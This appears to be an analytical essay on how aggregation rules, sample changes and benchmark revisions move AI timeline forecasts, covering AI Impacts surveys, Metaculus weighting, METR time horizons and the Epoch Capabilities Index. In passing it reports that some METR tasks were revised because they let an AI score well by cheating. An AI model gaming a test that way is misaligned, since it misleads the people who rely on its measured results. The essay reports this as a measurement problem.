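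Almost all of the 26-year move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes from pooling the two questions, and very little from the mathematics. If a newspaper reported that "new analysis delays AI by 26 years", that delay would be mostly the result of a decision to count the occupations answers.

Adamczewski rates the numerical impact of using the median as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities at each year or years at each probability. The median can be unstable on the occupations question, where answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. When the two groups are similar in size, a few people changing their answers can move the median from one cluster to the other.

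### Five forecasters and three dates

Another way to combine forecasts is the geometric mean of odds. One converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose five people give these probabilities that a milestone will have arrived by the end of each year:

| | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | Own median |
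|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 97% | 2030 |
| B | 90% | 95% | 97% | 2031 |
| C | 40% | 50% | 55% | 2040 |
| D | 30% | 40% | 45% | 2048 |
| E | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2100 |
| **Mean of the distributions** | **50%** | 56% | 59% | |
| **Median** | 40% | **50%** | 55% | |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 32% | 43% | **50%** | |

The group's 50% date is 2035 under the mean of the distributions, 2040 under the median of the medians, and 2045 under the geometric mean of odds. Changing the formula can therefore move the date by ten years even if no one in the group changes an answer.

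The rules also react differently when someone changes their opinion. If E raises their forecast from 0.1% to 1% in all three years, the median doesn't change and the mean rises by less than a fifth of a percentage point. But the geometric mean reaches 50% in about 2038, seven years earlier than before, because E's odds have gone up tenfold. People who like this rule argue that the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred is useful information, which the ordinary mean discards. That argument is good only if E has reasons for such confidence and didn't just type a small number.

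The geometric mean doesn't work for the AI Impacts survey, because many respondents' curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Extreme answers can be capped first, say at 1% and 99%, but then the result depends on the cap. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean roughly matches a geometric mean with every answer below 10% raised to 10% and every answer above 90% cut to 90%. He thinks this is severe trimming, since the survey asks half its respondents for the years when they expect the probability to reach 10% and 90%.

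### How much of the 13-year shift survives

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for AI to be able to do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by one year in the previous six. The obvious possible causes are the sample, which nearly quadrupled and drew on four new venues, and the calculation.

Neither the change in who was asked nor the change in how answers were combined explains much of the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. Grace and colleagues used nearly identical questions and recomputed the 2022 result with their new code, which is why the 2022 date is 2059 in some places, including Portfolio's article, and 2060 in others. Where they checked, the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

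A change in the mix of nationalities couldn't have caused the shift either. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected the tasks milestone 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Even if their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points in one year, the average forecast would have moved by only about two years.

The shift also appears in the raw answers, without fitting or averaging curves. Grace and colleagues trimmed the extremes from the number of years respondents gave for a 50% chance, and found that the expected wait had shortened by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). About one of those years would have passed anyway because the surveys were fourteen months apart, so the forecast date moved about 11 years earlier. Even the question format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined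 in 2022.

Adamczewski applied his rules only to the 2023 answers, so his work doesn't show how large the shift would be under the median. The shift would probably be similar, because the choice of rule has little effect on the 50% date within one round. His code is public, so someone could check this.

Most of the 13-year shift therefore looks like a real change in what researchers told AI Impacts. But the group's probability curve is fairly flat at that point, so a small change in probability moves the date by many years. Rough interpolation between the published percentiles gives the 2023 group about a 60% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2060, compared with 50% for the 2022 group. A rise of about ten percentage points after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is substantial, but it is a smaller change of opinion than "13 years in one year" suggests.

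Other forecasts from the same survey changed much less. The 10% date for all tasks came forward by two years, from 2029 to 2027, which was later than the 2025 that researchers had given in 2016. For 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the 50% dates came forward by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Grace and colleagues found later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare, so figures from this survey alone could be used to argue that AI researchers had become more cautious since 2016.

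The move from 2047 to 2042 in the next round has had less scrutiny. AI Impacts had planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, and it excluded people invited by mistake. The earlier change of code moved the tasks date by one year, so the new code is unlikely to explain a five-year move, but the effect of the exclusions is harder to guess.

### New people or new opinions

The AI Impacts survey is a repeated cross-section, meaning each round draws a new sample from the field. Only a panel, which surveys the same people again, can show directly whether individuals have changed their minds.

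Suppose a group's five members give medians of 2030, 2032, 2040, 2050 and 2060, so the group's median is 2040. If the person who said 2060 leaves and someone who says 2031 joins, the group's median moves eight years earlier, to 2032, even though none of the four who stayed has changed their forecast.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports one case in which researchers used both designs at once, in a survey from late 2019. The new respondents (the cross-section) gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same as the 2061 date from the 2016 survey. The researchers also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016 (the panel), and the panel's combined date had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076.

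This evidence is limited because the panel was small and the 14-year change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also warns that the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of the milestone, and that much of the 2019 data is therefore not directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 rounds. Still, the case shows how a steady average could hide opposite movements among old and new respondents.

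The Forecasting Research Institute built its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the public, with new questions in most waves. The institute did not repeat a question from the first wave until the eighth, in April and May 2026. Turnover between those two waves should be far smaller than between two rounds of the AI Impacts survey. Panelists can still skip a wave or drop out, so a clean comparison uses only those who answered both times.

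A panel also has drawbacks. Its members may become better forecasters with practice, or more attached to their earlier answers. It also represents the field as it was when they were recruited, so it leaves out the many newcomers who enter AI each year. A panel is therefore better than a cross-section for finding out whether anyone has changed their mind, but worse for finding out what researchers think now.

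LEAP and AI Impacts also define "expert" differently. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 expert respondents: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. AI Impacts aims to survey only people who have published at an AI venue. Much of the difference between a LEAP date and an AI Impacts date could therefore come from the respondents' different professions rather than a trend in expert opinion.

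The panel's experts disagree widely enough that its membership can affect the combined forecast. In 2025, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. LEAP has also asked its experts what share of the panel will choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. The outcome depends partly on who is still on the panel then. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later reworded.

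Self-selected groups can differ even more. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting survey, the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, about a decade earlier than the dates from AI Impacts. Part of the gap arises because the question leaves out physical work. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants, with some deliberate oversimplification, as junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040 and think it might have horrible consequences. Similarly, in the Müller and Bostrom survey, the groups recruited at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the shortest timelines, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

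An unusual group of forecasters can still be accurate. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had mostly been only slightly too optimistic. Adding superforecasters to a panel of AI experts to make a project more rigorous may therefore move its forecast dates later and, on this record, make them less accurate.

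### Recency weighting on forecasting platforms

The group of people forecasting on a platform changes every day. A predicted date entered in 2021 stays in the data even if the forecaster never returns, so platforms often give newer entries more weight. This reduces the influence of outdated forecasts, but it also makes the combined forecast depend on the weighting rule.

Suppose six old forecasts put a milestone in 2040 and four new ones put it in 2030. The unweighted median is 2040. If the platform starts counting each new forecast twice, the new ones outweigh the old by eight to six, and the graph of the median drops ten years to 2030 even though no one made a forecast that day.

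Metaculus has published a rule that favors recent forecasts much more steeply. It keeps each person's latest entry, numbers the entries from oldest (n = 1) to newest, and weights each in proportion to e^√n. For questions about dates, it then averages the distributions as AI Impacts does, but with these unequal weights. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest entries, fewer than 60 or about 3% of the total, carry half the weight, and the oldest 900 carry practically none.

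The median date for the general AI question is more than two years later in the second copy than in the first. If Metaculus used this rule at the time of the second copy, people who hadn't updated their forecast since the first had at most about 2% of the weight, so the delay would come almost entirely from forecasts entered in between. Some of these came from the roughly 300 newcomers and others from earlier forecasters who updated, and the two published medians aren't enough to tell which group moved the date.

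The weighting also makes the combined forecast sensitive to who takes part. If a famous warning about AI prompts a hundred alarmed readers to enter forecasts in one week, their forecasts will outweigh those of more than a thousand earlier forecasters until other people update. The new entries may be a sensible response to the warning, but the resulting drop comes from new people joining, not from earlier forecasters changing their minds.

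For years Metaculus also calculated a second combined forecast, which gave more weight to people with good track records. An old note with only "Metaculus: 2032" could refer to either forecast. Because a platform stores every entry, it can also apply a new rule for combining them to past entries and redraw the whole graph. This makes the series consistent, but the forecast that people read and quoted at the time is lost unless someone saved a copy.

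## Changes in the tests and curve fits behind a capability trend

The measurements behind an extrapolated trend can change, just as survey respondents can drop out or change their minds. METR revised its time horizon estimates three times in 2026. It introduced a larger task suite in January, corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March and added much longer tasks in November. Outsiders also reanalyzed its data in October and November. Such revisions can change the trend's level, its slope or both, and a change in slope matters much more for projections years ahead.

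### From test results to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. METR estimates a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR thinks these estimates are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a project than someone who works on it every day.

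Each AI model then attempts each task several times. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

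The same curve gives the 80% horizon. At p = 0.8 the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4, and therefore

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for the model. Putting both into the formula gives a β of about 0.58. The curve predicts that the model succeeds at 71% of one-hour tasks and 26% of 30-hour tasks. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would come with an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore very sensitive to the slope β, which is hard to estimate.

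On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can keep working, since the models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. If an error multiplies all horizons by the same factor, the line moves up or down but its slope doesn't change. Only an error that affects old and new models differently can change the doubling time.

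### January 2026: more tasks and new software

METR calls its original measurements Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1) and the January version Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The task suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of another 53, often because the old version was confusing or let an AI score well by cheating. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

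METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built to run the tests, with Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch had little effect. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, no model's horizon differed by more than about three minutes. METR attributes most of the changes below to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

| AI model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
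|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Results for the old models fell and results for the recent ones rose, which makes a trend steeper. The November version of GPT-4 looked more than 50% better than the March version on the old suite, but the two are practically equal on the new one.

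The additional long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and METR used estimated times for the others. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for possible errors in the estimated times.

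METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 estimates. Some of the other 19 were no longer available, some had been far behind the best models when they came out, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. So no model from before 2023 had a TH1.1 estimate.

### Why one doubling time fell and the other stayed the same

To draw a trend back to 2019, METR kept the TH1 values of those three early models and joined them to the new values. The result is a stitched series, one that combines values from an old and a new method. METR's doubling times depend on both the suite and the first year of the trend:

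| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (stitched) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (interval 129–211) | 131 days (interval 107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite shows faster progress than the old one since 2023 and since 2024, but the same rate since 2019. The trend since 2023 is steeper because it begins with GPT-4, whose estimated horizon fell on the new suite, and ends with models whose estimates rose. In the 32 months from the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1.

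A straight line fitted to the whole period since 2019 has nearly the same slope as before. The first three points did not change, and the value for Opus 4.5, the last point, rose by 11%, which adds only 0.15 of a doubling. At 196 days per doubling, there are more than 12 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The lower values for GPT-4 are far from either end of the period, so they mostly lower the estimated growth rate before 2023 and raise it afterward. As one would expect from this change, METR found that the stitched points fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones.

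The stability of the 196-day figure is therefore weak evidence that changing the tasks was harmless. METR had reused the points with the most influence on the slope, so the figure could not have changed much.

METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. Strictly, the doubling time is 21% shorter (131 days instead of 165), so the growth rate is 26% higher (165/131 = 1.26). The horizon multiplies by about 4.6 a year with a 165-day doubling time and 6.9 with a 131-day one.

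The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which is within the old confidence interval. METR warned that this offers only limited reassurance, because the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the TH1 tasks are still in TH1.1. With so much overlap, the shift is larger than chance in the choice of tasks would normally produce. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

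### March 2026: one mistake and several reasonable alternatives

The error METR corrected on 3 March was in the curve fit. Its code looked for the most likely h and β but also penalized large values of β, a common technique called regularization. The penalty was too strong and made every curve a little too shallow.

This affected strong and weak models in opposite directions. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly determine the high part of the curve. A shallower curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and a shallower curve makes the horizon too short. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. At 131 days per doubling, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

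The mistake prompted METR to check how much its results depended on choices that were not mistakes. These choices most affected the result for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model measured at the time, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so METR had little data on where the model's success rate would drop.

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. The logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so the fit has to become shallower to accommodate them. As a test, METR changed the data to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, so better results on easy tasks made the model look less capable on hard ones.

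METR also tried other curves, including one that assumes a small chance of failure on any task and several that don't assume a particular shape. To compare them, it left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family from the rest. A logistic fit with one slope shared by all models gave the best predictions, although METR's published horizons use a separate slope for each model.

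The table shows how several of these changes affect the measured horizon of Opus 4.6. The last column converts the reduction in horizon into days of progress, at 131 days per doubling.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Days of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower (typical of recent models) | 20–31 |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours | 54 |
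| Same slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes | 68 |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 85 |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | 97 |

The last row has the largest effect even though only about 15% of the tasks are public. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of these. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. If so, the 40% drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter near the top of the suite.

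The correction for errors in task lengths is the least certain. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimated times are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To measure the effect, METR added random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. For the best models, it could not rule out any reduction in the horizon from 0% to 60%.

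Nearly all these changes lower the 50% horizon, and many raise the 80% horizon. An analyst could therefore make Opus 4.6 look weaker or stronger by choosing which success rate to report. Even so, the changes have a limited effect on forecasts. Using only private tasks and correcting for errors in task lengths gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, about five months of progress below the published figure.

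The effect on the slope is also modest. On a straight line from the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubles about every 138 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 35% lower and GPT-4's were unchanged, the doubling time would be about 150 days.

Random error was the larger problem. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate of 12 hours was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee thought this had done a lot to make AI progress look faster.

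Readers who compare horizons also have to check when and how each one was estimated. The same GPT-5 model had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes under TH1 and 3 hours 34 minutes when METR first released TH1.1. Lee's April article listed it as 3 hours, presumably because of the March correction and some rounding. METR's explanatory page still used the TH1 figure in August 2026.

### What the autumn reanalyses added

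METR's method relies on the time a task takes humans to measure how hard it is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this measure on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then plotted each task's estimated difficulty against its human time.

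Overall, longer tasks were harder for AIs, roughly as METR assumes. But difficulty barely increased between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Going by the point estimates, their statistical models predicted results on held-out task families better than the shared-slope version of METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. The shared-slope version had itself beaten METR's published version on 11 of the 12. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these were outside METR's original confidence intervals.

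GPT-4 is in this range, so the trend since 2023 begins where human time is least informative. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and another of their results makes it unlikely that the fast growth since then is an artifact of models crossing an easy stretch of the scale. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the points almost coincided with METR's chart. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart is a good record of ability, even if "4 minutes" poorly describes what a particular model can do.

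In their data, an AI model's repeated attempts at a task also tended to all succeed or all fail. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been unanimous, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, so running the models more often cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks.

In late November, ErnestScribbler examined the times humans took to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact, and carried the uncertainty in them through to the horizons and doubling times. This made the confidence intervals of the horizons 14% wider. If METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, all horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every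 version of the analysis.

An error of a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it would move a forecast date by about five months. One possible error could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, the measured times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks. Recent models' true horizons would then be longer than METR's estimates, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

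### November 2026: longer and more open-ended tasks

METR stopped adding models to the TH1.1 chart after Claude Mythos Preview in May, when it first warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next suite, TH2, came out on 20 November with the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, the new suite includes tasks that are more open-ended and some that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

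The models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already found that AI does worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The share of open-ended tasks in a test can therefore change an AI's measured horizon even if the human completion times are accurate.

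The reported doubling time with TH2 is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is much shorter than the seven months in METR's original 2025 paper and somewhat shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023 on TH1.1, but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's article wrongly gives the original chart a doubling time of four months, which is close to the later TH1.1 figure for models since 2023. A reader relying on that article would conclude that the pace had hardly changed.

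Any trend line that runs from TH1.1 values to TH2 values is a stitched series, like the one from January. In January, the reused values were at the early end of a seven-year trend. This time the join is among the newest models, at the end forecasters extrapolate from, so a false jump would distort forecasts more. If a typical 20-hour task in TH2 is harder for AI than one in TH1.1, the first TH2 values will be too low and progress will seem to slow at the join. If it is easier, progress will seem to speed up.

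The only way to tell is to measure the same models on both suites. The earlier change of suite suggests how large the jump could be. Almost half of the tasks in TH1.1 were the same as before, yet GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, which is 0.63 of a doubling, or about ten weeks at 110 days per doubling. A month before TH2 came out, Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty among longer tasks might rise unusually slowly or quickly with human time. They added that checks that assume a straight line would not detect this.

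### One extrapolation with three doubling times

This example uses METR's figures from January 2026 and is not a current forecast. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will have a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and starts from the 320-minute horizon of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. The target is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times the starting horizon, so the horizon has to double almost exactly five times.

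| Trend | Doubling time | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, stitched | 196 days | 974 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 442 days | February 2027 |

All three doubling times come from the same METR post, but the dates they give span 17 months. Starting from the old estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 would add 0.15 of a doubling, which is 29 days on the slowest trend and 13 on the fastest. Even going from one end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 to the other, from 170 to 729 minutes, moves the date by only about nine months at 131 days per doubling.

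An error in the starting point shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of days, however distant the target, while an error in the doubling time shifts it by the size of that error for every doubling needed. Reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year, would take about 8.6 more doublings, and the slowest and fastest trends would reach it two and a half years apart.

### How much of the faster trend is real

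METR's headline doubling time was seven months in March 2025, and about 196 days on the data it had by the end of that year. The 89-day figure uses new tasks and also starts the trend in 2024. On the old tasks, the later start alone shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109, and the new tasks then shorten it to 89. The number of doublings per year rises from 1.9 to 3.4 and then to 4.1, so the later start accounts for two thirds of the increase. If one switches the tasks first, the later start accounts for all of the increase, because the stitched trend stays at 196 days.

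The result is less clear for a start in 2023. On the old tasks, the later start raises the rate from 1.9 to 2.2 doublings per year. Switching to the new tasks then raises it to 2.8, so the change in tasks contributes more if one changes the start year first.

Choosing a later start date is a change of method, but it affects the result only if horizons grew faster in later years. Results on the old suite already showed faster growth before METR changed any tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

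Those figures also show that trends fitted to short windows are unstable. Both doubling times, 135 and 185 days, are longer than the 109 days that METR later gave for the whole period since 2024 on the same suite. METR's figure includes models released after August. It would also include any jump between the last model of 2024 and the first of 2025, which neither year's trend would capture. METR published no confidence interval for its doubling times since 2024. It also doesn't measure every leading model, and each omission matters more in a window with few models. In August 2026, for example, its page had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

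A one-time jump can also look like a permanently faster trend. Suppose the horizon normally doubles every 196 days and a new training technique multiplies it by four, once. Over a two-year window that includes the jump, the horizon doubles 5.7 times, so the average doubling time is 128 days. A forecaster who extrapolates from that average would expect the horizon to keep doubling every 128 days, although the doubling time has already returned to 196. The arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, is an obvious candidate for such a jump in the period since 2024. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in December 2024.

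Other measurements suggest that at least part of the acceleration is real. Epoch AI looked for it in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. Those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so companies can use reinforcement learning most effectively. The fourth tests models without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. METR's tasks resemble the three measures that showed acceleration, so faster growth in its time horizon is good evidence of faster progress in software but weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade.

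*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection. It argues that claims about acceleration need a scale on which each step is an equal improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer is an equal change in temperature, and that no measure of AI has one. On this view, the bend in METR's trend could be a property of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example of unequal steps. The objection is more serious for a forecaster who treats the horizon as a measure of general intelligence than for one who wants to know when AI will complete month-long software tasks, since the second question is about the horizon itself.

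METR's November study of Anthropic concerns a later period than the faster trend it is sometimes cited as confirming. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, almost the same period that gave METR its 89-day doubling time. The study therefore found a further acceleration, beyond any that happened in 2024.

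This new acceleration is hard to see from outside the company. Zvi grants that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, and says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR's chart shows only public models, so an analyst fitting a new trend to it in late 2026 would have found it as hard to tell a jump from a faster trend as an analyst in January, even with perfectly measured horizons.

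## Changes in combined capability indices

AI models soon score near the maximum on any single benchmark (a standard set of test problems), so an index combines many benchmarks into one number that people can use to measure progress for longer. Its makers have to keep adding harder tests, and each addition can change the scores. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimates how hard each benchmark is and recalculates all the scores together. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of selected tests and issues a new version when the selection changes.

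### One scale for models that took different tests

The ECI uses item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did for METR's tasks, but treats a whole benchmark as one item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

As in METR's curve for task lengths, the score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

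Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index covers 41 benchmarks. Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark, because the results overlap. Two models tested on the same benchmark can be compared directly, and one model's scores on two benchmarks show which is harder. Exam boards link two years' papers in the same way, by including a few identical questions in both.

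Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the older one and model C only the newer one, and each scored 50%. Model B took both, and scored 80% on the older and 20% on the newer.

If A's capability is 120, the older benchmark's difficulty is also 120. A score of 80% requires a capability ln 4 / 0.1 = 13.9 points above the difficulty, so B's capability is about 134. B's score of 20% on the newer benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty another 13.9 points higher, at about 148, and C's capability is also about 148. C is therefore 28 points ahead of A, although they have no test in common.

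This conclusion depends entirely on B and could be wrong for several reasons. For example, B might have scored 40% on the newer benchmark if its developer had trained it heavily on similar problems. The benchmark would then look easier, with a difficulty of 138, and C would lose 10 points even though its own result hadn't changed. If ten models linked the two benchmarks and only B had this advantage, C would lose about one point.

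Saturated benchmarks also make poor links. A score of 97% on the older benchmark would place B 35 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 99% would place it 46 points above. A few mislabeled questions could easily cause this difference of two percentage points, which would move B and everything linked through it by 11 points. Between 80% and 82%, the same difference would move them by just over one point. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

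The third problem is that a single scale assumes every benchmark measures the same ability, which more data can't fix. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against this assumption because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, and it fits four abilities instead of one. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis that splits benchmark scores into general capability and "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models. If new benchmarks mostly reward Claudiness, adding them will raise Claude models' scores relative to other models' scores even if no model has changed.

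### Why the scores of old models change

The equation depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two scores can't change, so when the evidence about either model changes, the other models' scores change instead.

Suppose that, before this rescaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 0, GPT-5 at 2 and a newer model at 3. The newer model's ECI is 130 + 20 × 3/2 = 160. Epoch AI then adds a benchmark on which GPT-5 does unexpectedly well, and the new fit puts GPT-5 at 2.2. The newer model's ECI falls to 130 + 20 × 3/2.2, or about 157, even if Epoch AI never tested it on the new benchmark.

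In this example, the measured rate of AI progress, in points per year, is also 9% lower for every period. But the ratio between the growth rates of two periods stays the same, because the rescaling affects both equally. A ratio is therefore better than a difference in points for judging whether progress has sped up. The ratio can still change if the new benchmark changes the relative positions of the models on the trend line.

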